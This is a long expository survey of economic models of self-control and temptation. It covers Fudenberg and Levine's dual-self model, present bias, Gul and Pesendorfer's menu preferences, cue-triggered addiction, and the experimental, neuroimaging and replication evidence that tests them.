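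The first term is the reason to spend and the second is the reason to save. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

(1 + ψ)/(1 − s) = δ/[(1 − δ)s]

and therefore

s = δ/[1 + ψ(1 − δ)]

With δ at 0.95 and no self-control cost, she saves 95 percent of her wealth each period. If ψ is 1, she saves 0.95/1.05, or about 90.5 percent, and her spending nearly doubles, from 5 percent of her wealth to about 9.5 percent. A more patient person saves more at any given ψ.

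An observer who saw only the savings rate of 90.5 percent could not tell this person from someone with no self-control problem and a δ of 0.905. But the two would pay different amounts for commitment. The person without a self-control problem would pay nothing, while the other would be better off with slightly more than 7 percent of her wealth and no temptation than with all of her wealth and a lifetime of resisting temptation. This implausible result follows from the assumption that she is tempted every period to spend everything she owns.

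### The bank and the nightclub

People rarely carry all their wealth with them, so Fudenberg and Levine divide each period into a visit to the bank and a visit to a nightclub. At the bank, the person can't buy anything and decides how much pocket cash to take out. At the nightclub, she can spend no more than that, and whatever she doesn't spend goes back to the bank.

Decisions at the bank affect only later spending, which the short-run self doesn't care about, so the long-run self can withdraw exactly the amount it wants to spend, a fraction 1 − δ of the consumer's wealth. At the nightclub she spends all of it, as both selves want, without using self-control. Her savings rate goes back up to δ, whatever her ψ. An observer could therefore see perfectly patient saving from someone who would find it very hard to resist temptation.

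Her self-control problem appears when she unexpectedly receives cash at the nightclub. Let x be her pocket cash and z the windfall. If she spends c, she maximises

(1 + ψ) log c − ψ log(x + z) + [δ/(1 − δ)] log(w + z − c)

where the last term is the value of the wealth she takes into the next period, leaving out a constant. Spending one more unit at the nightclub is worth (1 + ψ)/c to her. If she spends all the cash she has, saving one more unit is worth 1/x, because she chose x to balance the two in the first place. She therefore spends everything as long as (1 + ψ)/(x + z) is at least 1/x, which simplifies to

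z ≤ ψx

Suppose she has 300 dollars in her pocket, wealth of 300,000 dollars and a ψ of 0.35. She will spend all of any windfall up to 105 dollars. If she wins 1,000 dollars, she uses self-control, spends about 106 dollars and saves the rest. If she had been at the bank when she learned of the 1,000 dollars, she would have taken out one extra dollar for the evening.

The prediction that people spend windfalls down to the last dollar is extreme. Fudenberg and Levine note that if there were several nightclubs between visits to the bank, the person would keep some of the money. They still expect her to spend more of a cash windfall than of one paid into her account. It is harder to explain why money should tempt anyone when the choice is between payments rather than things to enjoy. They suggest that the short-run self may respond to money as a cue for pleasure, but they do not explain when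 or why this happens.

Limiting access to a temptation can also backfire when someone else sets the limits. Some smokers buy cigarettes by the packet, even though cartons are much cheaper, to avoid having many in the house. Fudenberg and Levine point out that if a law allowed shops to sell cigarettes only on the first day of each month, some of these smokers would stock up on cartons and smoke more.

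### Rabin's paradox

Fudenberg and Levine also use the nightclub to explain a puzzle about risk. In 2000, Matthew Rabin considered someone who, at any wealth below $350,000, would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. Standard theory values each outcome by the total wealth it leaves her with. Rabin showed that, under this theory, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670 when she has $340,000. Many people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second.

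The result follows because small differences compound. If she refuses the small bet, an extra dollar must be worth almost 5 percent less to her after a win than after a loss, a difference of 205 dollars in her wealth. If the same is true of every 205-dollar increase in her wealth, an extra dollar is worth less than a tenth as much to her once she is 10,000 dollars richer, so even an enormous prize adds very little value.

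In the bank and nightclub model, the two bets draw on different money. The small one is about pocket cash. As long as she would spend the whole gain, someone with logarithmic utility and pocket cash x refuses the bet if

(x − 100)(x + 105) < x²

which holds whenever x is below 2,100 dollars. The large bet could cost her 4,000 dollars, more than most people carry, so the loss would have to come from the bank. She therefore compares it with her total wealth, and she accepts if that is at least 4,026 dollars. Someone with 300 dollars in her pocket and 300,000 in the bank refuses the small bet and accepts the large one, as people seem to do. She refuses the small bet even if her ψ is only 0.05 and she would save most of the gain, because losing 100 of her 300 dollars would hurt so much.

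This explanation depends mostly on the bank. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that a present-biased person with the same bank, and with β equal to 1/(1 + ψ), would make the same choices between bets at the nightclub. So the explanation is not evidence for two selves rather than present bias.

In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, Fudenberg and Levine (2011) concede that people in experiments avoid small risks even more than Rabin's example suggests, and that their original model could match this only with implausible parameters. They made the short-run self more averse to risk and let people commit to a style of spending. The revised model accounts for most of the results they examined if one assumes subjective interest rates of 1 to 7 percent a year and a short-run self that looks one day ahead.

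The 2011 paper also redefines pocket cash as the amount a person feels entitled to spend, rather than the money in her wallet. She may set this amount with a mental rule such as "no more than 100 dollars tonight". This definition is more realistic now that people carry bank cards, but an observer can't count the money in a mental account. Fudenberg and Levine reply that one can calculate the amount from the model's other parameters and check that it is a sensible sum for a day's spending. We think this check is reasonable but weak, because many different values would look sensible.

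### Cake, fruit salad and a seven-digit number

Fudenberg and Levine link the long-run self to working memory when they identify that self with deliberate thinking. The link is an added assumption, not part of the definitions of the two selves, and they support it with an experiment on dessert choice.

Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999), in *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, asked people to memorise a two- or seven-digit number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. They expected the cake to have more immediate emotional appeal and the fruit to seem the better choice on reflection. As Fudenberg and Levine describe the procedure, each person walked to a table, took a ticket for one of the desserts, and went to a second room to report the number and the choice. Some people saw real desserts on the table, while others saw photographs.

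| Share choosing cake | Two digits | Seven digits |
|---|---|---|
| Real desserts | 41% | 63% |
| Photographs | 42% | 45% |

With real desserts, memorising the longer, seven-digit number raised the share of people choosing cake by 22 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. With photographs, the difference was 3 points and not significant. The longer number therefore seems to have mattered only when the cake was in front of people. If it had simply made them choose carelessly, it should have changed their choices between photographs as well.

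It is unclear whether anyone has repeated this exact experiment. In 2000 Andrew Ward and Traci Mann reported a similar effect of mental load on people who normally restrained their eating. This supports the general idea, but they did not repeat the dessert choice. *Learning From (Failed) Replications* describes a study that used mental load to examine how deliberation affects charitable giving. The first results were large and statistically significant, but the researchers could not reproduce them with the same procedure. We therefore treat the 22-point difference as suggestive and would not use it to estimate how much a given load weakens anyone's self-control.

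### Why the cost might be convex

A linear cost can account for the dessert results if a mental load raises ψ. Fudenberg and Levine prefer a convex cost, under which resisting each further unit of temptation adds more to the cost than the one before. They reason that if memorising a number uses up mental resources and makes self-control harder, then self-control, which uses the same resources, should make further self-control harder too.

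Suppose that total mental effort is the square of the load on a person's mind, and that resisting the cake adds 2 units to the load. If remembering the two-digit number takes up 1 unit, resisting raises the effort from 1² to 3², an increase of 8. If remembering the seven-digit number takes up 3 units, resisting raises the effort from 3² to 5², an increase of 16. Someone for whom the long-run benefit of choosing fruit is worth 12 units of effort would choose fruit while remembering the short number and cake while remembering the long one.

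The dessert experiment alone can't show that the cost is convex, and Fudenberg and Levine say that both versions fit its results equally well. They also rely on psychological research suggesting that willpower is a limited resource, but later attempts to replicate that research have had mixed results. Telling the two versions apart requires looking at other kinds of choice.

One such choice involves adding an option that the person does not take. Fudenberg and Levine borrow an example in which someone prefers broccoli to frozen yogurt but chooses the yogurt when ice cream is also available. The table uses illustrative numbers and a self-control cost equal to the square of the pleasure the person gives up.

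| | Pleasure now | Value before self-control | Value after self-control, without ice cream | Value after self-control, with ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 1 | 10 | 10 − 1² = 9 | 10 − 3² = 1 |
| Frozen yogurt | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 − 2² = 4 |
| Ice cream | 4 | 2 | not available | 2 |

Without ice cream, she chooses broccoli. When ice cream is available, broccoli becomes too hard to stick to, so she settles for yogurt. A linear cost (ψ = 1) could not produce this switch, because the ice cream would add 2 to the cost of both broccoli and yogurt, and broccoli would stay ahead, 7 to 6.

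The switch breaks the consistency rule of revealed preference, since she chooses broccoli over yogurt from one menu and yogurt over broccoli from another. The polite guest who left the last apple broke the same rule without feeling any conflict. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't tell whether an inconsistency comes from temptation or from good manners. Convex costs also violate the axioms that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed for choices between menus, although the linear version of the model satisfies them.

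Convex costs also imply that people find it easier to resist a reward they may never receive. Suppose the fruit is better than the cake by 3 units overall, but resisting the cake means giving up 2 units of pleasure now. With a squared cost, the cost of resisting is 4, so the person chooses cake. Now suppose she will get the dessert she picks only if a coin lands heads. The fruit's expected advantage and the expected pleasure given up both fall by half, to 1.5 and 1, but the cost of resisting falls by three quarters, from 4 to 1, so she chooses fruit.

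In 1995, Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma had found a similar pattern, in which people reversed their preferences between earlier and later rewards less often when the rewards were uncertain. Fudenberg and Levine say they learned of these data only after writing their first paper, which makes the result more persuasive than if they had designed the model to fit it. Other theories of how people weigh probabilities can also explain the finding.

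### The trouble with timing

The model divides time into periods, and its predictions depend too much on how long those periods are. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, identify this as a fault in their earlier work. Since the short-run self cares only about the current period, it is fully tempted by a reward that arrives now and not at all by one that arrives a period later. A commitment can therefore be very valuable if made one period before the temptation, but is worthless if made in the same period. This would be true whether the period lasted a day or a minute, and the model doesn't specify its length.

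Convex costs create another problem, because they make self-control depend far more on short delays than it does in real people. Suppose that resisting a temptation costs the square of its size, and that someone faces two temptations of size 2. Resisting both costs (2 + 2)², or 16, if they come together, but only 2² + 2², or 8, if they come a few seconds apart and fall in different periods.

To fix the first problem, Fudenberg and Levine replace the myopic short-run self with one that cares somewhat about the future. This short-run self discounts each period by δμ, where μ is between 0 and 1, while the long-run self discounts by δ. If μ is 0, this is the original model. The cost of self-control now depends on how much an action lowers the highest present value the short-run self could get, including future rewards.

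To illustrate the effect, the table gives the reward that would persuade someone to wait one more day instead of taking 100, if she has to make a binding choice today. It sets ψ at 0.5 and, for simplicity, leaves out the long-run self's own discounting.

| When the 100 would arrive | Myopic self (μ = 0) | Less myopic self (μ = 0.5 per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 150 | 120 |
| In 1 day | 100 | 111 |
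| In 2 days | 100 | 106 |
| In 7 days | 100 | 100.2 |

The myopic self makes the person very impatient about today and perfectly patient about everything after that. With the less myopic self, her impatience fades gradually as the rewards move further away, which is closer to what experiments find. But temptation then also affects choices about the near future. Someone planning tomorrow's meals may already be giving in a little, so an observer can't assume that a plan made in advance reflects only what the long-run self wants.

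To address the second problem, the 2012 paper adds a stock of cognitive resources, which self-control depletes and which recovers over time. Resisting one temptation therefore makes it harder to resist another a few seconds later, and two temptations in quick succession have almost the same effect as two at once. The stock makes no difference if a person makes only one decision.

With the stock, the model can also describe someone who resists a constant temptation for a while and then gives in, a familiar pattern that the earlier model could not produce when circumstances stayed the same. The person may instead resist for a while and then pay to have the temptation removed. Fudenberg and Levine say that this is consistent with an experiment that Daniel Houser and colleagues reported in 2010.

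Even if self-control does not draw on a stock of resources, a lasting temptation can be harder to resist than a brief one. Suppose that giving in would make someone worse off by 3 overall, while each act of resistance makes her worse off by 2. She will resist an offer she gets only once. If the same offer will be there again tomorrow, resisting on both days would make her worse off by 4, so she gives in today. A person who turns down a slice of cake at a restaurant may therefore finish a whole cake at home, even though her preferences are the same in both places.

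Nobody can observe the stock of cognitive resources directly, and it has no natural unit. Fudenberg and Levine show that different assumptions about how it runs down, recovers and affects a person can describe exactly the same choices. Someone who gives in to temptation on the third evening might have run out of willpower slowly or failed to recover it overnight, and an observer may not be able to tell which from her choices alone.

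## Rival explanations of impulsive choice and the experiments that test them

Someone who gives in to temptation on the third evening may have run out of willpower, which is possible in Fudenberg and Levine's model, but other theories explain the same choice without a short-run self. One theory treats her as playing a game against her future selves. Another treats her as a single person with stable preferences who finds it unpleasant to have tempting options within reach. A third holds that cravings sometimes control her behaviour, and a fourth that she has no self-control problem and is reacting sensibly to an uncertain future. All of these theories can explain choices that look impulsive, so an observer needs other kinds of evidence to decide among them.

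### A game between present and future selves

A person may drop today's plan tomorrow, so the β–δ formula alone does not predict what she will do. Laibson, and later O'Donoghue and Rabin, therefore treat a sophisticated person as a series of players, one for each period. Each player maximises the β–δ sum, counting her own period as the present, and in equilibrium makes her best choice given what all the later players will do. Unlike Shefrin and Thaler's doers, the players all care about the future, and they disagree only because each counts a different period as the present.

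This kind of game often has more than one equilibrium. Suppose that β is 0.5 and δ is 1, that an unpleasant task lowers her utility by 5 on the day she does it, and that each day of delay lowers her later utility by another 2. If she expects to do the task tomorrow, she weighs the loss from waiting as 0.5 × (5 + 2) = 3.5, which is less than 5, so she waits. If she expects to do it in two days, the loss is 4.5, and she still waits. If she expects to do it in three days, the loss is 5.5, so she does it today. She is therefore willing to act on one day in three, but her preferences don't determine which day. Doing the task today, tomorrow or the day after are all equilibria.

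The equivalent dual-self person, with a ψ of 1, does the task at once, as she did with the four-week report. Fudenberg and Levine count this single prediction as an advantage of their model. They note that the game between selves also has several equilibria when applied to saving, although Christopher Harris and Laibson obtained a unique one by shrinking the "present" almost to an instant. They also concede that several equilibria may describe some situations well.

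According to Fudenberg and Levine, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue pointed out that the two models differ in whether the long-run self cares about future costs of self-control. A long-run self who foresaw those costs but did not care about them would behave exactly like a present-biased person.

### One person with tempting options

In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) explain temptation without assuming a second self or a change of preferences. They ask how a person ranks menus before choosing from them. In their example, someone prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger in the morning but knows she will crave the hamburger at noon, so she may pick a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers.

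Three of their assumptions come from standard theory. The person can rank all menus consistently, her ranking has no sudden jumps, and mixing two menus with the same third menu in the same proportions does not change which she prefers. The new assumption is set-betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then a menu that combines them lies between the two:

A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

A person who felt no temptation would judge a menu by its best item, so adding B to A would make no difference to her. Under set-betweenness, adding B can make a person worse off, but never worse off than with B alone.

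Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person meets these assumptions exactly when she values every menu A by

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y stand for any items on the menu. The function u gives the value of an item when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. She chooses the item with the highest u + v. Her cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting item and the one she takes.

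Suppose that for the guest with the crisps, u is 5 for a handful and 3 for the whole bowl, while v is 1.5 for a handful and 2.5 for the bowl. With both on offer, she compares the sums of u and v, which are 6.5 and 5.5, and stops after a handful. The menu is worth 6.5 − 2.5 = 4 to her, whereas a handful alone would be worth 5. The dual-self model with a ψ of 0.25 gives the same totals, because it is a special case of Gul and Pesendorfer's formula when its cost is linear and v equals ψ times the pleasure of the moment. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory is more general about what can tempt a person, while Fudenberg and Levine's is more general about how the cost grows.

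In the extreme case that Gul and Pesendorfer call overwhelming temptation, the person always takes the most tempting item. She then behaves the same way as a sophisticated person whose preferences change over time. The two theories predict different behaviour only for someone who can resist. She may pay to have the hamburger taken off the menu even though she would not have ordered it.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that set-betweenness excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Someone who doesn't know whether she will crave sweet or salty food might accept a menu of broccoli and chocolate, or one of broccoli and crisps, but like a menu with all three less than either. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation may be random or build up as menus get longer, but they leave such cases out to stay close to standard theory.

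*Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control* (Ahn, Iijima and Sarver, 2020) combines the two approaches. It uses Gul and Pesendorfer's model of self-control to describe a naive present-biased person over an unlimited horizon, where the usual model of changing preferences runs into technical difficulties.

### Cravings that take over

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, assume that addicts' drug use is often a mistake, that experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger this mistake, and that they understand the problem and try to manage it. In their model, a person in a cold mode considers every consequence of a choice, including the chance that a cue will put her into a hot mode. In the hot mode, she takes the drug whatever her preferences are.

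Suppose that a former smoker is deciding whether to go to a party. Staying at home is worth 0 to her, the party is worth 4 if she doesn't smoke, and it is worth −8 if she does. If p is the chance that the party puts her into the hot mode, going is worth

4(1 − p) − 8p = 4 − 12p

and she goes as long as p is below one third. With p at 0.2 she goes, and one time in five she smokes. After years of heavier smoking p might be 0.5, and she would stay at home. Her decision about the party reflects her preferences, but a cigarette she smokes there does not.

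In Fudenberg and Levine's terms, the cost of self-control is zero in the cold mode and infinite in the hot mode. Changing the stakes can therefore distinguish the theories. A large enough penalty for smoking would make a person with a finite ψ resist at the party. In the strict hot-mode model, the penalty would make her more likely to stay at home but would have no effect once a craving had begun. Programmes that pay drug users for clean tests do increase abstinence, which suggests that people keep some control, although the payments may also lead them to avoid cues. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that choices alone can do much to distinguish regret over a mistake from regret over giving in when the cost of self-control was unusually high.

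*A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* presents a later model that combines cues with two selves and covers sudden changes in generosity and risk-taking as well as impatience. Choice data alone are not enough to test it fully.

### A consistent person in an uncertain world

A promised reward may never arrive. Suppose a person with a δ close to 1 thinks any promised payment has a 25 percent chance of falling through, whatever its date. She values 110 tomorrow at 82.5, so she takes 100 now. Offered 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31, she values them at 75 and 82.5 and chooses the 110. She answers today exactly as someone with a β of 0.75 would, but she has no present bias.

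The difference may appear 30 days later. If her doubt was about the payer's honesty and the payer turns up with the money, she now has reason to trust the promise of 110 tomorrow, so she sticks to her plan. A person with a β of 0.75 takes the 100. News can change a consistent person's plans too, but she would not pay to prevent herself from responding to it. She should be willing to pay for the freedom to decide later. Economists call this a preference for flexibility, and David Kreps formalized it in 1979.

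Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin (2013) showed that trust can greatly affect how long children wait for a reward. They gave 28 young children the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Beforehand, an adult had promised each child better art supplies and had either brought them or returned without them. Children who saw the adult keep the promise waited about 12 minutes on average, and the others about 3. Nine of the 14 children in the first group waited the full 15 minutes, compared with one of 14 in the second. The groups were small, but the difference was very large, and the experimenters varied only the adult's reliability.

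Uncertainty may also explain the data from Keren and Roelofsma that seemed to favour a convex cost of self-control. Fudenberg and Levine give the figures, converted from Dutch guilders to dollars.

| Share choosing the earlier reward | Both rewards certain | Both rewards with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 175 dollars now or 192 in 4 weeks | 82% | 39% |
| 175 dollars in 26 weeks or 192 in 30 weeks | 37% | 33% |

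The β–δ model cannot produce this table, because halving the chance of both rewards leaves their relative values unchanged. With a convex cost, a less likely reward is disproportionately easier to resist. In 2008, Yoram Halevy proposed instead that immediate rewards appeal to people because they are certain, so making them uncertain removes their advantage. Fudenberg and Levine warn that Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman did not find the effect of uncertainty in a very small sample in 2005, so it is still unclear how important the effect is.

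A similar pattern occurs with no delay. Manel Baucells and Franz Heukamp offered people a choice between 9 euros for certain and an 80 percent chance of 12 euros, and 58 percent took the 9 euros. When the choice was between a 10 percent chance of 9 euros and an 8 percent chance of 12 euros, only 22 percent preferred the 9 euros. Fudenberg and Levine explain this by saying that an unlikely prize is less tempting. Psychologists had long explained such results by the special appeal of certainty, without reference to self-control.

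*Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall, 2013) extends Gul and Pesendorfer's theory to someone who expects temptation but doesn't yet know what will be best for her. She may want to rule out some options in advance and keep others open.

### Where present bias and self-control costs agree

Fudenberg and Levine's consumer with unexpected cash at a nightclub shows how closely two of the models can match. Let x be her pocket cash, z the windfall, c her spending and V the value of the wealth she keeps. The dual-self person and the present-biased person maximise, in that order,

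(1 + ψ)u(c) − ψu(x + z) + δV

u(c) + βδV

If β equals 1/(1 + ψ), multiplying the second expression by 1 + ψ gives (1 + ψ)u(c) + δV. This differs from the first expression only by ψu(x + z), which does not depend on how much she spends, so both people spend the same amount of any windfall. If each has 300 dollars in pocket cash and wealth of 300,000 dollars, and ψ is 1 (so β is 0.5), either would spend all of a 300-dollar windfall. After a 1,000-dollar windfall, either would spend about 601 dollars in total, including the pocket cash.

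Fudenberg and Levine also claimed in 2006 that the two people would choose the same bets, but this does not follow from the formula they used. The term ψu(x + z) is fixed only once a person knows what she has won. While she is choosing, it varies with the bet, because each bet would leave her with different amounts of cash to resist spending.

The point matters for bets with prizes too large for her to spend at once. Suppose she can either take 480 dollars for certain or toss a coin for 1,000 dollars. The table shows the gain in utility from each choice, relative to an evening with no offer.

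| | 480 for certain | Coin toss for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased person (β = 0.5) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Dual-self person, 2006 formula (ψ = 1) | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Dual-self person, 2011 formula (ψ = 1) | 1.03 | 0.90 |

A present-biased person takes the $480, while a person described by the 2006 dual-self model chooses the coin toss. The present-biased person gives half weight to every dollar she saves, so the larger prize adds little for her. The person in the dual-self model values savings in full but subtracts a self-control cost, which grows more and more slowly as the prize gets larger.

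The 2011 paper changes the assumption about what tempts her. She now chooses the bet and plans her spending at the same moment, and Fudenberg and Levine measure her temptation by whichever of the two bets her short-run self would enjoy more. That amount is the same whichever bet she picks, so with a linear cost it cannot affect the ranking. The equivalence with present bias therefore holds for any bets. Under the earlier assumption, it holds for bets whose prizes she would spend in full. Under either assumption, records of how people spend small windfalls cannot show whether their problem is a β or a ψ.

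### Predictions that differ

The models make different predictions about whether a person would pay to remove an option from a menu when she expects to resist it. They can also be compared using the menu of broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream that Fudenberg and Levine took from Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini.

| Theory | Pays to lose an option she would resist? | Can adding ice cream move her from broccoli to yogurt? |
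|---|---|---|
| Game between selves | No | No |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | Yes | No |
| Dual-self, linear cost | Yes | No |
| Dual-self, convex cost | Yes | Yes |
| Hot mode | Only if she might lose control | No |
| Uncertain future | No, and she may pay to keep it | Only if the longer menu gives her new information |

The switch to yogurt would be good evidence for a convex cost, but the example is an illustration, not an experimental result. Dekel and colleagues also have a different explanation, in which the person doesn't know how strong her temptation will be, and yogurt is a compromise she can stick to if it turns out to be strong.

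Mental load experiments only partly distinguish the theories. If memorising a number makes people choose cake more often, a dual-self theorist can say that the load raised ψ. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that a defender of present bias can say that it lowered β, though they find this less natural. A load effect does count against the simplest version of the uncertainty theory, because memorising a seven-digit number gives people no new reason to doubt that they will receive the fruit salad.

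### One valuation system or two

Brain imaging seemed at first to settle the matter in favour of two systems. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned 14 people as they chose between a smaller gift certificate sooner and a larger one later, with delays ranging from the same day to six weeks. The ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and some related regions were more active when one of the certificates was available that day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex responded to all the choices, regardless of delay. When people could have something immediately, relatively greater activity in the second group of regions was associated with choosing the later reward. The team proposed that the first group gives extra weight to the present, like β, and that the second discounts evenly, like δ. Fudenberg and Levine cited the study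 as a reason to prefer a model with two selves to one in which a person's selves at different dates play a game with one another.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) tested the idea by keeping the immediate reward constant. Participants repeatedly chose between $20 now and a larger amount six hours to 180 days later. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how quickly they discounted the future, then looked for brain activity that tracked the value of the delayed reward. They found it in the same regions that McClure's team had linked to immediate rewards. If those regions valued only immediate rewards, their activity would not have changed with the later amount. The activity also fell more steeply with delay in impatient people than in patient ones.

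The two results are compatible. An immediate reward is usually worth more to a person than a delayed one, so a single system that tracks value would be more active when something is available today. In 2010 Kable and Glimcher reported a further experiment in which some choices were between rewards at least 60 days away. These regions did not respond specially when one reward was immediate. People were also about as impatient when both rewards were distant as when one was immediate, which neither the β–δ model nor the original dual-self model predicts. McClure's team had meanwhile repeated their first finding with thirsty people who chose between squirts of juice or water minutes apart, but the greater value of an immediate drink could also explain that result.

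Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) studied how self-control might work if the brain has one valuation system. Dieters rated 50 foods separately for taste and healthiness, then chose between each food and a neutral one. The researchers compared 19 people who often turned down tasty but unhealthy food with 18 who rarely did. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the value that people placed on the food. This activity reflected both health and taste in those with good self-control, but only taste in the others. A region of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people successfully controlled themselves, and it appeared to influence the valuation region. On this view, self-control changes the weight given to health within a single valuation, without having to overrule a second one.

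Correlations of this kind can't show that the lateral region causes restraint. Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) came closer by briefly disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses. Disrupting the left side led people to choose immediate rewards over larger delayed ones more often. It did not change their choices between two delayed rewards or how attractive they rated the rewards. People seemed to value the later reward as much as before but to be less able to act on that judgment.

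These studies weaken Fudenberg and Levine's appeal to separate brain systems, but not the mathematics of their model. Their game reduces to a single maximisation, which one valuation system with an adjustable weight could carry out. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula likewise adds u and v before the person chooses. The imaging results are stronger evidence against the idea that each self has a separate utility function stored in the brain, where an observer could find it.

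### Does self-control run down?

The evidence that willpower is a limited resource once looked strong. In a typical experiment, people first do a task that requires self-control, such as suppressing a habit, and then a different kind of task. If willpower is limited, those given a harder first task should do worse on the second. In a 2010 review of 198 such tests, the average effect was 0.62 standard deviations, fairly large for psychology.

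Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) then ran the same procedure in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. The first task was to press a key for words containing the letter e. In the hard version, participants had to withhold the key press if the e was next to a vowel or one letter away from it. The effect on the second task was 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

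Defenders of the theory objected that the first task had not required people to overcome an established habit. Kathleen Vohs, a leading researcher on depletion, and her colleagues (2021) responded with a study of 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, using procedures chosen with help from experts on the theory. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations and not significant, and the data were four times as likely under no effect as under an effect of the size the team considered plausible. When the researchers included participants whom their rules had excluded, the effect rose to 0.08 and became significant. A 12-laboratory study led by Junhua Dang the same year found a significant effect of 0.10.

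A few minutes of effort therefore seem to reduce later self-control very little, if at all. This is a problem for the stock of cognitive resources in Fudenberg and Levine's 2012 model, at least if that stock is supposed to run down in minutes. It is less of a problem for convex costs, because they concern temptations that a person resists at the same time, and these experiments gave people one task after another. But convex costs have still lost most of the support that Fudenberg and Levine drew from the depletion research. The experiments leave open whether a whole day of temptation wears people down.

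### Effort, money and complexity

Most evidence for present bias came from choices about money, which people don't consume when they receive it. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) therefore ran experiments on both money and work. In the first week, participants divided tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters, between a day in the second week and a day in the third. In the second week, they divided the tasks again, knowing some work would start immediately. The researchers then picked one of the decisions at random and had participants carry it out. Everyone had to do a minimum of work on both days, so nobody could avoid the trouble of logging in.

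When the first day arrived, people assigned about 9 percent less work to it than they had in advance. The researchers estimated β at roughly 0.89 for work and about 0.97 for money, which is close to no bias. Uncertainty does not easily explain the whole group's shift towards delay. A bad day at university could have led some people to put off work, but good days should have had the opposite effect.

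Unlike many earlier studies, the experiment followed the same people over time. Halevy (2015) showed why this matters by asking people to choose between earlier and later payments, then asking them again when the earlier payment had become immediate. At least half kept to their original choices, but a quarter of these people gave answers on a single day that looked like a preference reversal. About half of the people who changed their minds had shown no such reversal in their same-day answers. An observer who gives a questionnaire only once can therefore see inconsistency where there is none and miss it where it exists.

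Later work supports the contrast between effort and money, with some reservations. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer (2021) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles in which people divided a budget between dates. People were present-biased on average, and results differed between studies mainly because of the type of reward. The difference shrank when Imai and colleagues corrected for researchers' tendency to publish results that show a bias. In a separate experiment, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) estimated β at about 0.83 for unpleasant tasks and found that people predicted their future choices as if they had almost no bias.

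Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea raised a different doubt in *Complexity and Time* (2023). They gave people problems that required the same repeated discounting as a delayed payment, but paid the result immediately. Many people still undervalued the amounts in the pattern that economists attribute to impatience. Those who made larger errors on these problems also looked more impatient in ordinary choices between earlier and later payments. Some of what economists have measured as β is therefore probably difficulty with arithmetic. This explanation fits financial choices better than the Greek-letter task, where people divided the same work twice and could easily picture both days.

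### Who pays to lose an option?

Demand for commitment should be the clearest sign of a self-control problem. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered 710 customers an account that paid no extra interest and blocked withdrawals until a date or savings goal the customer chose. Twenty-eight percent opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in a control group. Women whose earlier answers had shown preference reversals were more likely to open an account, as one would expect if they knew about their bias.

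In the experiment with Greek letters, 59 percent of participants asked for a rule that made their first-week decision more likely to count, and these people had shown more present bias than the rest. But hardly any of them would pay even 25 cents for the rule. Either their present bias was small or most of them underestimated it.

Food choices point to the second explanation. Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger (2020) let shoppers choose groceries for home delivery in advance and then change the order when the food arrived, and many did. About half the shoppers accepted an offer to make their advance choices binding, but the people who had changed their orders most were less likely to accept. Those who most needed commitment were apparently least aware that they needed it, so an assistant that offered help only to users who asked for it would miss many of them.

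Some people also accept commitments for reasons unrelated to self-control. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered gym members a choice between a fixed payment and the same payment on condition that they exercised at least a certain number of times. Many chose the conditional payment. But a good number also accepted a contract that would pay them only if they exercised less often, and the same people tended to accept both. The second contract solves no obvious problem, so confusion or a wish to please the experimenters is a more likely explanation.

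Gym contracts are just as hard to interpret. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that members on a monthly contract paid more than 17 dollars per visit, although they could have bought passes for 10 dollars a visit. They attributed this mainly to overconfidence about future self-control. Fudenberg and Levine reply that people have had a lifetime to learn how impulsive they are and much less time to learn how unpleasant a gym is, so a mistake about the gym seems more natural. They also suggest that people may carry little cash because they fear theft, rather than to limit their own spending. Someone with that motive would treat a windfall the same way whether she received it in cash or in her bank account.

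Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, found that some consumers commit themselves in advance to indulgence rather than restraint. They have trouble spending money on anything they regard as a luxury, so they choose, for example, a cruise over money that they know they would put towards necessities. They want help overcoming their restraint. A model that always identifies the long-run self with thrift and the short-run self with pleasure would infer their preferences incorrectly.

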